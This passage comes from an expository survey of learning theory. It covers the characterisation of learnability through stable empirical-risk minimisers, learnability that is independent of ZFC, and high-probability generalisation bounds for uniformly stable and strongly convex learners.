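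This rule is still consistent, at the slower rate $\varepsilon_{\text{cons}}(\sqrt n)$. It also generalises, with an expected absolute gap of at most $3M/\sqrt n$, because it uses only a small fraction of the sample to choose its output, and the rest serves as a test set.

We still have to show that $A'$ is an AERM, which is less obvious. A hypothesis chosen using only 100 of 10,000 examples could fit the full sample much worse than the best hypothesis does. In a learnable problem, this gap must shrink to zero as the sample grows.

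### What the smallest training error reveals

The reason is what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the main converse lemma. If a problem is learnable, then under every distribution

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lvert \min F_S - F^\star\rvert \;\le\; 2\,\varepsilon_{\text{cons}}(k) + \frac{2M}{\sqrt n} + \frac{2Mk^2}{n}$$

for any $k$ between 2 and $n/2$. The smallest empirical risk is thus a good estimate of the best achievable population risk, even when the hypothesis that attains it is a bad one. In the missing-data problem, the vector $e_j$ along an unrecorded coordinate has population risk 1/2, but its empirical risk of 0 is exactly the population risk of the best vector.

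The proof applies $A$ to $k$ examples drawn at random from $S$, with replacement. This amounts to sampling from the uniform distribution on the $n$ examples in $S$, under which the population risk is $F_S$. A universally consistent rule must work under every distribution, including this one, so the output has an empirical risk close to $\min F_S$.

Now suppose $k$ is much smaller than $\sqrt n$, so that the $k$ picks are probably all different. With $n = 10{,}000$ and $k = 10$, the probability of a repeat is below half a per cent. If there is no repeat, the picks are $k$ independent draws from $D$, and the output's population risk is close to $F^\star$. The output is independent of the examples that were not picked, so its empirical risk is close to its population risk. Hence $\min F_S$ is close to $F^\star$. Choosing $k = n^{1/4}$ gives the fourth root in the theorem.

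The lemma can also show that a problem is unlearnable. Suppose the inputs are uniform on $[0,1]$, the labels are fair coin tosses, and every function from $[0,1]$ to $\{0,1\}$ is an allowed classifier. For any sample, some classifier fits it perfectly, so $\min F_S = 0$ for every $n$. But $F^\star = 1/2$, so by the lemma no rule can learn this class.

### Any two of the three properties imply the third

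By the lemma, $F^\star$ and $\min F_S$ are close in a learnable problem. A rule is consistent when $F(A(S))$ is close to $F^\star$, an AERM when $F_S(A(S))$ is close to $\min F_S$, and generalising when $F(A(S))$ is close to $F_S(A(S))$. By the triangle inequality, any two of these properties imply the third. Since $A'$ is consistent and generalising, it is also an AERM, which completes the proof.

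A rule can also have just one of the properties. ERM on the missing-data problem is an AERM but does not generalise and is not consistent, while a rule that always returns the same hypothesis generalises but usually has neither of the other properties. A rule that is only consistent is harder to construct, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give one for a problem in which each example $z$ is a number in $[0,1]$, each hypothesis $h$ is a finite set of such numbers, and the loss is 1 if $z$ belongs to $h$ and 0 otherwise. The empty set is always optimal, with risk 0. Their rule returns the empty set if some number appears twice in the sample, and otherwise returns the sample itself.

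A sample from a continuous distribution never has repeats, so the rule returns the sample. The returned set has empirical risk 1, the worst possible, but population risk 0, because a fresh number almost surely falls outside any finite set. The rule is therefore not an AERM and does not generalise. It is also unstable, since the loss at a number is 1 if that number was in the sample and 0 if not.

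Yet the rule learns under every distribution. Suppose we draw 100 times from a uniform distribution on $N$ numbers. If $N = 50$, a repeat is certain, and the rule returns the empty set. If $N = 10{,}000$, the sample has no repeats with probability about 0.61, but then the sampled numbers carry only 1 per cent of the probability. In general, a sample without repeats is strong evidence that most of the probability lies on numbers outside the sample.

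An individual rule can learn without being stable, and the theorem guarantees only that the problem also has a stable rule. This cannot happen in supervised classification, because every universally consistent rule there is an AERM and generalises.

Reversing the loss, so that it is 1 when $z$ lies outside $h$, gives a problem that cannot be learned. Under a continuous distribution every finite set has population risk 1, so every rule is consistent. ERM can return the sample, which has empirical risk 0. It is then consistent and an AERM but has a generalisation gap of 1, which would be impossible in a learnable problem. In supervised classification, a problem is unlearnable if ERM is inconsistent on even one distribution. In the general setting another rule might succeed where ERM fails, but a violation of the two-out-of-three result still proves that the problem is unlearnable.

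### When the rule is ERM

Mukherjee and colleagues' conclusion still holds for ERM if we measure stability by removing an example and averaging the absolute change in the loss on that example. With this definition, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that universal stability, universal consistency and universal generalisation are equivalent for ERM throughout Vapnik's setting. The proof uses the fact that removing an example never lowers ERM's loss on that example, so the changes all have the same sign and cannot cancel.

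For other rules, changes in loss can cancel. One rule for Kutin and Niyogi's coin-guessing problem returns the majority value when the majority is clear, but near a tie it returns 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. Both guesses are about equally good near a tie, so the rule is a consistent AERM, but removing any single 1 there reverses the guess. With ten thousand fair coin tosses and the threshold in the 2010 article, the absolute change in loss averages about 0.45. A characterisation of learnability that required every consistent AERM to be stable in this sense would therefore be false.

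### Randomised rules and a universal algorithm

Allowing the rule to randomise gives a stronger theorem. Let $A'$ now choose $\sqrt n$ of the examples at random and run $A$ on those. Each example is chosen with probability $1/\sqrt n$, so replacing it changes the expected loss at any test point by at most $2M/\sqrt n$. Thus $A'$ is uniformly stable, with no averaging over positions. Since $A$ must succeed under the uniform distribution on $S$, the expected empirical risk of $A'$ is within $2\varepsilon_{\text{cons}}(\sqrt n)$ of the minimum on every sample. A problem is therefore learnable if and only if some rule, possibly randomised, is uniformly stable and nearly minimises the empirical risk on every sample.

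In the coin-guessing problem, no useful deterministic rule is uniformly stable, so a rule that is both useful and stable must be randomised. With ten thousand tosses, the randomised rule takes a majority vote among 100 chosen at random, and replacing one toss changes its expected loss by at most 0.01. If 60 per cent of the tosses are ones, the vote is wrong about 2 per cent of the time. In a convex problem, the learner can instead return the average of the random outputs, because the loss of the average is no greater than the average loss.

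This theorem leads to an algorithm that learns every learnable problem. Given $n$, it searches all symmetric randomised rules, meaning those that ignore the order of the examples, for the one that minimises

$$\sup_{S}\,\big(F_S(A(S)) - \min F_S\big) \;+\; \sup_{S,\,S',\,z}\,\lvert f(A(S);z) - f(A(S');z)\rvert,$$

where $S$ and $S'$ differ in one example. It then applies that rule to the data. The objective is the worst excess training error plus the worst instability, so the search amounts to regularised ERM over learning rules. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues bound the expected excess risk by $4\varepsilon_{\text{cons}}(\sqrt n) + 8M/\sqrt n$. (They bound each term by the whole objective and add the results. Since the objective is already the sum of the two terms, half of this bound is enough.)

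For coin guessing we can do this search by hand. If the sample contains $n/2 + j$ ones, with $j \ge 0$, guessing 0 has an excess training error of $2j/n$. Let the rule guess 1 with probability $\min(1, 1/2 + cj)$, and treat samples with more zeros symmetrically. The instability is then $c$, and the largest expected excess training error is about $1/(8cn)$. The objective is the sum of the two, which is smallest at $c = 1/\sqrt{8n}$, where it equals $1/\sqrt{2n}$. For 100 tosses, the best rule guesses at random if there are 50 ones, always guesses 1 if there are 65 or more, and has an objective of 0.071. Majority vote has no excess training error, but its instability is 1, so its objective is also 1.

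This works because the number of ones in 100 tosses can take only 101 values. Suppose instead that a hospital records twenty yes-or-no measurements and a label for each patient. There are about two million possible records and about $10^{474}$ possible samples of 100 patients, and a rule must specify a distribution over hypotheses for each sample. With real-valued measurements, the number of samples is infinite. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the algorithm completely infeasible and present it as a proof that a generic method exists.

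### A dimension for the general setting?

By this characterisation, a problem is learnable exactly when it has a stable AERM, but the theorem provides no way to find out whether one exists short of searching the space of rules. The VC dimension is much more convenient, because anyone can show that it is at least 10 by exhibiting ten points and 1,024 classifiers that label them in every possible way. The theorem's main practical lesson is that a designer may need to look beyond ERM, but never beyond AERMs. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues asked for a more combinatorial condition, and also whether some form of regularised ERM is always sufficient.

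Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues (2017) answered the first request negatively in *A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms*. ZFC is the standard system of axioms for mathematics. They studied the problem with the reversed loss, in which the learner must name a finite subset of $[0,1]$ that captures as much probability as possible. They allowed only distributions concentrated on countably many points, which excludes the continuous distribution that made the problem unlearnable. Whether a learner exists then depends on the continuum hypothesis, the statement that no infinite set is larger than the natural numbers but smaller than the real line.

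Their proof turns learning into a game. Alice sees a finite set $S$ of points and sends Bob at most $k$ of them. Bob must then name a finite set that contains all of $S$. If the points are natural numbers, Alice can send the largest, and Bob names every number up to it. If the continuum hypothesis holds, two points are enough for $[0,1]$. We can then order the interval so that each point has only countably many predecessors, and fix a numbered list of each point's predecessors. Alice sends the last point of $S$ in this order and the other point of $S$ that comes latest on its list. Bob names both points and everything earlier on the list.

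The strategy gives a learner that collects Bob's answers to every pair of points in its sample. If we draw $n+1$ points and hold one out at random, the learner trained on the rest can miss that point only if it is one of the two that Alice would send for the whole set. This happens with probability at most $2/(n+1)$. So with 100 examples, the learner misses at most 2 per cent of the probability on average, under every allowed distribution.

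More generally, $k$ points are enough exactly when $[0,1]$ is smaller than $\aleph_k$, the $k$-th infinite size after that of the natural numbers. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen proved that the ZFC axioms do not settle the continuum hypothesis. These axioms are also compatible with $[0,1]$ being larger than every $\aleph_k$, in which case Alice and Bob have no strategy and no learner exists. ZFC can therefore neither prove nor refute that the problem is learnable.

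This rules out any dimension of finite character, meaning one where finitely many points and hypotheses are always enough to show that the dimension is at least $d$. Ben-David and colleagues compare two models of set theory that contain the same real numbers and the same finite sets. Any such dimension has the same value in both models, but the problem is learnable in only one. The result holds even if the learner need only come within 1/3 of the best possible probability, so using a separate dimension for each level of accuracy does not help.

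The 2010 theorem still holds, and it implies that the existence of a stable AERM for this problem is also independent of the axioms. Narrower settings can still have a dimension, as binary classification does, and the question does not arise in stochastic convex optimisation because every problem there is learnable. *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms* (Taylor, 2019) distinguishes this independence from undecidability in Alan Turing's sense, which concerns questions that no computer program can answer in finite time. Here, the axioms do not settle whether a certain function exists.

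### Must a learner be measurable?

The learner in this argument depends on an ordering of the interval that comes from the axiom of choice and that nobody can write down. Hart (2019), in *Machine learning and the Continuum Hypothesis*, objected that no Borel-measurable learner exists, which rules out every function regular enough for ordinary probability theory. On this view, the problem is unlearnable whether or not the continuum hypothesis holds.

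The idea behind the main converse lemma gives a quick proof. We draw a large sample $S$ uniformly from $[0,1]$ and run the learner on a few points picked from it. To succeed under the uniform distribution on $S$, the learner must return a finite set containing most of $S$. But the points it did not see are independent of the ones it saw, so each has probability 0 of falling in that set. This is a contradiction unless the learner is so irregular that these probabilities are undefined.

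Hart's objection is persuasive for this problem. It shows that the independence result depends on defining a learner as an arbitrary function. Hart also notes that the motivating advertising problem, where the points are visitors to a website, does not need $[0,1]$. Rational numbers could label the visitors just as well, and then Alice needs to send only one point.

### Impossibility without set theory

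More recent results rule out dimensions for other learning tasks without relying on the continuum hypothesis. Lechner and Ben-David (2023), in *Impossibility of Characterizing Distribution Learning*, consider a learner that must estimate an unknown distribution belonging to a given class. They call a countable list of conditions a finitary characterisation if a class is unlearnable exactly when it meets all of them, and if a finite part of the class is enough to show that it meets any one.

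Suppose such a list exists. Take unlearnable classes $H_1, H_2, \dots$ that get closer and closer to a single learnable class $H_0$. Each $H_k$ meets the $k$-th condition, and so does some finite part of it. The union of these finite parts meets every condition, so it should be unlearnable. But for any target accuracy, all but finitely many of the parts are so close to $H_0$ that learning $H_0$ is good enough, and the remaining parts contain only finitely many distributions. The union is therefore learnable, which is a contradiction.

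This argument does not exclude characterisations with a separate condition for each level of accuracy, like the one that works for regression. Lechner and Ben-David stated this limit in *Inherent limitations of dimensions for characterizing learnability of distribution classes* (2024), and ruled out those characterisations too in *No Scale Sensitive Dimension for Distribution Learning* (2026). However, distribution learning with the usual measure of error falls outside Vapnik's setting, because that error is not an average of losses over examples.

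Independence from ZFC also arises in problems closer to ordinary classification. Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026), in *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC*, study learners that see only positive examples and must return a classifier from the given class. In their main example, each classifier labels as positive either a single point, or all of a large set $X$ plus one extra point from a list $b_1, b_2, \dots$. A learner that has seen many different points of $X$ but no extra point must return all of $X$ and guess the extra point. Choosing at random among 100 extra points keeps the expected error from a wrong guess below 1 per cent. A deterministic learner must instead vary its choice with the sample, but if $X$ is large enough, it always makes the same choice throughout some infinite part of $X$.

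As in coin guessing, a randomised rule can do something that no deterministic rule can. The obstacle arises only for very large sets of possible examples. If there are fewer than $\aleph_\omega$ possible examples (the smallest size above every $\aleph_k$ with $k$ finite), three combinatorial conditions determine exactly which classes a deterministic learner can learn. This covers every countable set, and so any data a computer can store.

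## How often can a stable learner still be far off?

Learnability, as defined so far, concerns the average over samples. Markov's inequality converts a bound on this average into one that holds for a single sample with probability at least $1-\delta$, but the result grows like a power of $1/\delta$. In supervised classification, every learnable problem has a guarantee that grows only with $\log(1/\delta)$.

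### A rule that fails completely on a few samples

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that this doesn't carry over to Vapnik's general setting, even for a consistent ERM that is stable on average. In their example, each data point consists of a number $x$ from a continuous distribution on $[0,1]$ and two independent fair signs, $y$ and $s$. Two good hypotheses have losses $y$ and $-y$, so both have population risk 0. A bad hypothesis consists of a finite set of $k$ numbers and a sign $c$. Its loss is $cs/(2k)$ if $x$ belongs to the set and 1 otherwise. A fresh $x$ almost surely falls outside the set, so every bad hypothesis has population risk 1.

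For an even sample size $n$, if the signs $y_i$ do not cancel, one of the good hypotheses has an empirical risk of at most $-2/n$ and every bad one has at least $-1/(2n)$, so ERM returns a good hypothesis. If the $y_i$ cancel, both good hypotheses have empirical risk 0. Unless the signs $s_i$ also cancel, a bad hypothesis that covers the whole sample can then have an empirical risk slightly below 0, so ERM returns a bad hypothesis, with excess risk 1.

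With 10,000 examples this happens in about one sample in 126, so the expected excess risk is only 0.008. The failure probability shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, so even a million examples only reduce it to 0.0008. A guarantee that grows with $\log(1/\delta)$ would require the probability to shrink exponentially. ERM is stable on average here because replacing one example matters only near a tie, but it is not uniformly stable.

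### Splitting the sample and choosing among several runs

A different learner can solve the same problem reliably by boosting the confidence, a method that goes back to Robert Schapire in 1989. The learner splits the sample into $a+1$ equal parts, runs the original rule on each of $a$ parts, and returns the output with the lowest average loss on the remaining part.

Suppose the rule's expected excess risk on one part is $\varepsilon$. By Markov's inequality, a single run exceeds $e\varepsilon$ with probability at most $1/e$. The runs are independent, so all of them exceed it with probability at most $e^{-a}$, and five runs are enough to bring this below 1 per cent. The held-out part then has to identify a good output. This adds an error of order $M\sqrt{\log(a/\delta)/n'}$, where $n'$ is the number of held-out examples. (The printed theorem has the full sample size in place of $n'$.)

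In the example above, 10,000 data points allow five runs on 1,666 points each. The probability that all five return a bad hypothesis is less than three in a billion. If at least one run succeeds, testing on the held-out data is certain to identify a successful run, because a bad hypothesis has a loss of 1 on practically every fresh point.

Each run uses only a fraction of the data, so splitting helps only when high confidence is required. Take regularised ERM with $L = B = 1$, losses between 0 and 1, and 10,000 examples. At $\delta = 0.01$, the single-sample bound from Markov's inequality, $2LB/\sqrt{\delta n}$, is 0.2, and splitting gives about 0.23. At $\delta = 10^{-6}$, the Markov bound is 20, which is useless, while splitting the data into fifteen runs and a held-out part gives 0.45.

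### Bounds for uniformly stable rules

Uniform stability is a stronger assumption that removes the need for splitting. Even a rule with $\gamma = 0$, which ignores its data, has a generalisation gap that fluctuates on the scale of $M/\sqrt n$. Every bound on the gap therefore contains a sampling term of order $M\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n}$. The bounds differ in the stability term they add to it.

Bousquet and Elisseeff's 2002 argument treats the gap as a function of $n$ independent examples. Replacing one example changes the population risk of the output by at most $\gamma$ and its empirical risk by at most $\gamma + M/n$. Colin McDiarmid's bounded-differences inequality says that a function which moves by at most $c$ per replacement exceeds its mean by more than $c\sqrt{n\log(1/\delta)/2}$ with probability at most $\delta$. Since the mean gap is at most $\gamma$,

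$$F(A(S)) - F_S(A(S)) \;\le\; \gamma + \left(2\gamma + \frac{M}{n}\right)\sqrt{\frac{n\log(1/\delta)}{2}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The stability term is $\sqrt n$ times larger than in the bound on the average. When $\gamma = 1/\sqrt n$, the average gap goes to zero but this term stays constant however much data there is.

Feldman and Vondrak improved on this in 2018 with a technique from differential privacy. Their argument uses $1/\delta$ independent samples, because the largest gap among them is roughly the gap that a single sample exceeds with probability $\delta$. A randomised selector picks one of these samples with probability proportional to $e^{\eta \cdot \text{gap}}$, and the gap of the chosen sample is on average within $\log(1/\delta)/\eta$ of the largest. Each example has little influence on the choice, so selecting in this way raises the expected gap by at most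 about $\eta M(\gamma + M/n)$. Choosing $\eta$ to balance the two errors gives a stability term of order $\sqrt{\gamma M\log(1/\delta)}$.

They also showed that the mean square of the gap is of order $\gamma^2 + M^2/n$, which suggested that the stability term should be proportional to $\gamma$. In 2019 they proved such a bound, with a stability term of order $\gamma\log n\log(n/\delta)$. Olivier Bousquet, Yegor Klochkov and Nikita Zhivotovskiy reduced this term to $\gamma\log n\log(1/\delta)$ in 2020 and asked whether the remaining $\log n$ was necessary. In August 2026, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen proved that the $\log n$ is unnecessary in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*.

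The table gives each stability term for $n = 10{,}000$, $\gamma = 0.01$, $M = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, leaving out constants. The sampling term, calculated the same way, is 0.02.

| Bound | Stability term | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002 | $\gamma\sqrt{n\log(1/\delta)}$ | 2.15 |
| Feldman and Vondrak, 2018 | $\sqrt{\gamma M\log(1/\delta)}$ | 0.21 |
| Feldman and Vondrak, 2019 | $\gamma\log n\,\log(n/\delta)$ | 1.27 |
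| Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy, 2020 | $\gamma\log n\,\log(1/\delta)$ | 0.42 |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026 | $\gamma\log(1/\delta)$ | 0.046 |

The values do not fall steadily, because the 2019 and 2020 bounds improve on the 2018 one only for very stable rules. With these numbers, the 2020 term is smaller than the 2018 term when $\gamma$ is below about 0.0026.

### How the last logarithm disappeared

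The 2020 paper had turned the problem into one about sums of random variables. For each $i$, let $S^{(i)}$ be the sample with $z_i$ replaced by a fresh $z_i'$, and let

$$g_i(S) = \mathbb{E}_{z_i'}\left[F(A(S^{(i)})) - f(A(S^{(i)}); z_i)\right].$$

Here $g_i$ compares a model's population risk with its loss on Ann, whose record was left out of training. By stability, the average of the $g_i$ is within $2\gamma$ of the generalisation gap. Ann is a fresh case for this model, so $g_i$ has mean zero when the other records are fixed. If the $g_i$ were independent, their average would be of order $M/\sqrt n$. They are dependent because the models train on nearly the same records, but replacing any one record other than Ann's changes $g_i$ by at most $2\gamma$.

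Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy controlled this dependence by grouping the examples into larger and larger blocks and bounding each level's contribution. There are about $\log_2 n$ levels, which produced the logarithm. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen handle all the examples at once.

The proof first splits each $g_i$ into its average given $z_i$ alone and a remainder $h_i$. The averages are independent of each other and produce the sampling term. Each remainder has mean zero when only $z_i$ is fixed, and also when everything except $z_i$ is fixed.

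Next, suppose each example is just a fair sign $\epsilon_i$. The two conditions force $h_i$ to be $\epsilon_i$ times a function of the other signs that has mean zero and changes by at most $2\gamma$ when one of them flips. To show that $\sum_i h_i$ is rarely much larger than $n\gamma$, it is enough to bound the mean of $e^{t\sum_i h_i}$ by a constant for some $t$ of order $1/(n\gamma)$. An elementary inequality separates this exponential into two factors. One involves only the sum of squares of the $h_i$, which McDiarmid's inequality controls. The other is a product whose mean has the form

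$$\mathbb{E}\prod_{i=1}^n\big(1 + \epsilon_i a_i(\epsilon)\big),$$

where each $a_i$ is small, does not depend on $\epsilon_i$, and changes by at most order $1/n$ when another sign flips.

This mean equals the expected number of fixed points of a random map. Draw $u_1, \dots, u_n$ uniformly from $[-1,1]$, and send a sign vector $x$ to the vector whose $i$-th entry is $+1$ if $u_i \le a_i(x)$ and $-1$ otherwise. The probability that $x$ is sent to itself is $\prod_i (1 + x_i a_i(x))/2$, and summing over all $2^n$ sign vectors gives the mean. If the $a_i$ were constants, the map would send every vector to the same one, which would be the only fixed point. Since the $a_i$ vary only slightly, two vectors are rarely both fixed. Counting pairs of fixed points shows that the expected number of fixed points stays below a constant that does not depend on $n$, so the bound has no logarithm.

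Finally, the proof returns to arbitrary data by giving each example an independent twin and letting a coin decide which of the two enters the sample. With the pairs fixed, only the coins are random, and the argument for signs applies after a small correction. The result is a bound on every moment of the gap:

$$\left(\mathbb{E}\,|F(A(S)) - F_S(A(S))|^p\right)^{1/p} \;\le\; 33p\gamma + M\sqrt{\frac{2p}{n}}, \qquad p \ge 2.$$

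Applying Markov's inequality to the $p$-th power of the gap shows that the gap exceeds $e$ times the right-hand side with probability at most $e^{-p}$. Taking $p = \log(1/\delta)$ gives the bound in the table.

### Stable learners that do this badly

Qinghua Liu and Zhou Lu showed in 2020 that some uniformly stable learners have a gap of order $\gamma + M/\sqrt n$ with constant probability. So neither term can be smaller in general, but their result does not show how the gap must grow as $\delta$ shrinks. In 2020, Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy found dependent sums as large as the theory allows. However, individual terms in these sums can be of size $n\gamma$, far outside the range of a bounded loss, so no learning algorithm had produced them.

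The obvious way to turn them into an algorithm fails because it makes the loss too large. Suppose each example contains a fair sign $x$, let $T$ be the sum of the $n$ signs in the sample, and let the loss contain the term $-\gamma T x$. A fresh sign has mean zero, so the gap is $\gamma T^2/n$. With probability around $e^{-p}$, $T$ is of order $\sqrt{np}$, which makes the gap of order $\gamma p$, as required. But the loss then has size $\gamma\sqrt{np}$, which, with the numbers in the table, already reaches the maximum loss of 1 at $p = 1$.

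*The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability* (Dewasurendra, August 2026) avoids this by giving each example a very large number of independent random signs, or features. Any one feature is extremely unlikely to be positive on five eighths of the sample, but with enough features, exactly one reaches that level with a probability the designer can choose. As a feature approaches this threshold, the learner lowers the loss where the feature is positive and raises it where the feature is negative. The change is gradual enough to keep the learner $\gamma$-stable, and its size stops growing at order $\gamma p$. It cancels in the population, where the feature is equally likely to be positive or negative, but not in the sample, so the gap is of order $\gamma p$ while the loss stays in its range.

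Groups of features with different size limits cover different values of $p$. A single learning problem then has, for every $p$ from 1 up to a constant fraction of $n$,

$$P\left(F(A(S)) - F_S(A(S)) \;\ge\; c\,\min\left\{M,\; \gamma p + M\sqrt{p/n}\right\}\right) \;\ge\; e^{-p},$$

where $c$ is a universal constant. Together with the upper bound, this settles the worst case up to constants.

The loss is ordinary absolute error, but the learner is highly artificial. For 10,000 examples, the construction needs more than $10^{67}$ features. The theorem rules out a better bound that uses only $\gamma$, $M$, $n$ and $\delta$, but Dewasurendra notes that convexity or a fixed low-dimensional representation might still give smaller tails.

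### What the constants do

"Up to constants" hides a great deal here. Suppose $\gamma = 1/\sqrt n$, $M = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, so that $p = \log 100 \approx 4.6$. The August 2026 moment bound then limits the gap to

$$\frac{e\left(33 \times 4.605 + \sqrt{2 \times 4.605}\right)}{\sqrt n} \approx \frac{421}{\sqrt n}.$$

A gap between losses in $[0,1]$ cannot exceed 1, so this bound is uninformative until $n$ reaches about 178,000. The simpler tail bound printed in the paper becomes informative only at about 363,000. In November, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen gave a second proof whose slightly different constants lower the threshold to about 169,000.

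For the hospital, with 10,000 patients and $\lambda = 0.02$, $\gamma$ is 0.01. The August bound on the gap is about 4.2 and the 2002 bound is about 3.1, so the oldest result is still tighter at this sample size, although both are useless. At $\delta = 0.01$, the new stability term is smaller than the old one only above about 18,000 examples.

The lower bound is just as loose in the other direction. In November, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen also constructed a worst-case learner for which $c = 1/256$ and every $p \ge 1$ is allowed. With the hospital's numbers, the resulting lower bound guarantees a gap of only 0.00026 in at least 1 per cent of samples. Even under a fixed rule, coin-toss losses fluctuate by 0.012 at that probability. The stability terms of the upper and lower bounds have the same form but differ by a factor of more than 20,000.

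The November proof improves the bound more when examples differ in influence. It replaces $\gamma$, the largest effect of any example, with the root mean square of the effects. If a rule trains on only 100 of its 10,000 examples, and each of those 100 can change the loss by $\gamma$, the root mean square is $\gamma/10$.

### Excess risk can shrink faster than the gap

For a very stable rule, the sampling term dominates the bound on the gap, and this term is unavoidable in general. Excess risk is different because it compares two vectors, $\hat w$ and $w^\star$, on the same distribution. If the two have similar losses on most examples, their sampling errors largely cancel.

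The Bernstein condition makes this precise. It requires a constant $C$ such that, for every $w$,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big(f(w;z) - f(w^\star;z)\big)^2 \;\le\; C\,\big(F(w) - F(w^\star)\big).$$

(If several vectors are optimal, $w^\star$ may depend on $w$.) So a vector with small excess risk must also have nearly the same loss as $w^\star$ on most examples. If $x$ is the excess risk, the sampling error in the comparison is of order $\sqrt{Cx\log(1/\delta)/n}$ instead of $M\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n}$. Suppose the remaining errors add up to $a$. Then

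$$x \le a + \sqrt{\frac{Cx\log(1/\delta)}{n}} \qquad\text{implies}\qquad x \le 2a + \frac{C\log(1/\delta)}{n},$$

because the square root is at most $x/2 + C\log(1/\delta)/(2n)$. The sampling error now contributes at the rate $1/n$.

Strongly convex Lipschitz losses satisfy the condition. At distance $r$ from $w^\star$, the left-hand side is at most $L^2r^2$ and the excess risk is at least $\lambda r^2/2$, so $C = 2L^2/\lambda$ works. Without curvature, $C$ can be very large. For example, let $w$ lie between $-1$ and $1$, let $f(w;z) = zw$, and let $z$ be a random sign with mean 0.01. Then $w^\star = -1$. At $w = 1$ the mean squared difference in loss is 4 but the excess risk is only 0.02, so $C$ must be at least 200. With 10,000 examples, $C/n$ is at least 0.02, which is no better than the usual $1/\sqrt n$ rate.

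Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Stability and Deviation Optimal Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n)*, combined the Bernstein condition with uniform stability. For ERM with losses between 0 and $M$, they bounded the excess risk by a constant times

$$\left(\gamma\log n + \frac{M + C}{n}\right)\log(1/\delta)$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. For strongly convex losses, $\gamma$ is of order $L^2/(\lambda n)$, and the whole bound becomes $L^2\log n\log(1/\delta)/(\lambda n)$.

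This nearly answered a question from the 2009 paper *Stochastic Convex Optimization*, which proved an $L^2/(\lambda n)$ rate for the expected excess risk of strongly convex ERM and asked whether the same rate holds with high probability. The paper could get a logarithmic dependence on $1/\delta$ only by assuming a smooth population risk and accepting a worse dependence on $\lambda$. Uniform convergence could not help, because it fails for these problems even close to the optimum.

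In November 2026, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen removed the last $\log n$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every exact minimiser satisfies

$$F(\hat w) - F(w^\star) \;\le\; \frac{1310\,L^2\log(e^2/\delta)}{\lambda n},$$

in any dimension and without smoothness. If the optimiser stops within $\tau$ of the smallest empirical risk, the bound grows by $L\sqrt{2\tau/\lambda}$.

The proof uses the minimum value of the empirical risk as a function of the sample. Replacing one example changes this value by about the change in that example's loss, divided by $n$. Replacing a second example as well moves the minimiser only slightly, so it alters the effect of the first replacement by an amount of order $L^2/(\lambda n^2)$. This interaction between any two examples is weak enough for the new concentration theorem to apply directly. The minimiser need not be unique, as long as the empirical risk rises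 by at least $\lambda r^2/2$ at distance $r$ from the set of minimisers.

Under further conditions, the excess risk can shrink faster than $1/n$. When estimating a mean under squared loss, the sample mean has expected excess risk exactly $\sigma^2/n$, so a faster rate requires the variance $\sigma^2$ to be small as well. For smooth losses, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen prove a rate of $1/n^2$, up to confidence factors, when the variance of the gradient at the optimum is itself of order $1/n$. They assume that the empirical risk is close to its minimum wherever its gradient is small, which allows some non-convex problems. They also give a counterexample to a similar theorem that Zhu and colleagues published in 2025. The counterexample meets all the conditions of that theorem and has a best possible risk of 0, but ERM's excess risk is at least 1/2 on every sample.

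The generalisation gap can also shrink quickly if the loss is nearly always small. Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy show that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the population risk is at most twice the empirical risk plus a term of order $(\gamma\log n + M/n)\log(1/\delta)$. The $1/\sqrt n$ term therefore disappears from the bound for a model that fits its training data almost perfectly. The November paper also removes the $\log n$ from this stability term, and uses the variance of the fitted model's loss for the sampling term. If losses lie in $[0,1]$ and the population risk is 0.01, the standard deviation of the loss is at most 0.1, compared with a maximum of 0.5 in general.

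### Regularised ERM with a tuned penalty

A convex loss without curvature gets its strong convexity from the penalty, so the rate depends on how fast $\lambda$ shrinks. Applying the November bound to the penalised loss, whose Lipschitz constant is at most $L + \lambda B$, and adding the bias gives

$$F(\hat w_\lambda) - F(w^\star) \;\le\; \frac{\lambda B^2}{2} + \frac{1310\,(L + \lambda B)^2\log(e^2/\delta)}{\lambda n}.$$

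For large $n$ the best weight is about $\lambda = 51\,(L/B)\sqrt{\log(e^2/\delta)/n}$, and the bound is then about

$$51\,LB\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(e^2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The rate is again $1/\sqrt n$, as it must be for general convex losses. But the bound now grows more slowly as $\delta$ shrinks, because $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}$ replaces the $1/\sqrt\delta$ from Markov's inequality. Reducing $\delta$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 multiplies the Markov bound by 10 but this bound by only 1.3.

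In practice the older methods often give better bounds. The excess risk cannot exceed $2LB$, because $F$ is $L$-Lipschitz and no two vectors in the ball are more than $2B$ apart. At $\delta = 0.01$ the new bound, with $\lambda$ chosen to minimise it exactly, falls below $2LB$ only when there are at least about 22,000 examples. Even for very large samples, it is smaller than $2LB/\sqrt{\delta n}$ only when $\delta$ is below about one in 7,000. At $\delta = 10^{-6}$ and $n = 10{,}000$, where splitting gave 0.45, the new bound is still above $2LB$. A hospital that wanted a provable guarantee at high confidence would do better to split its data, although the theorem shows that regularised ERM does not need splitting to get the right dependence on $\delta$.

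### Losses without a ceiling

Most of the bounds in this section assume losses between 0 and $M$ and a fixed limit $\gamma$ on the effect of one example. Neither assumption holds for the hospital's cost estimate under squared loss, where one exceptionally expensive patient can move the estimate by any amount.

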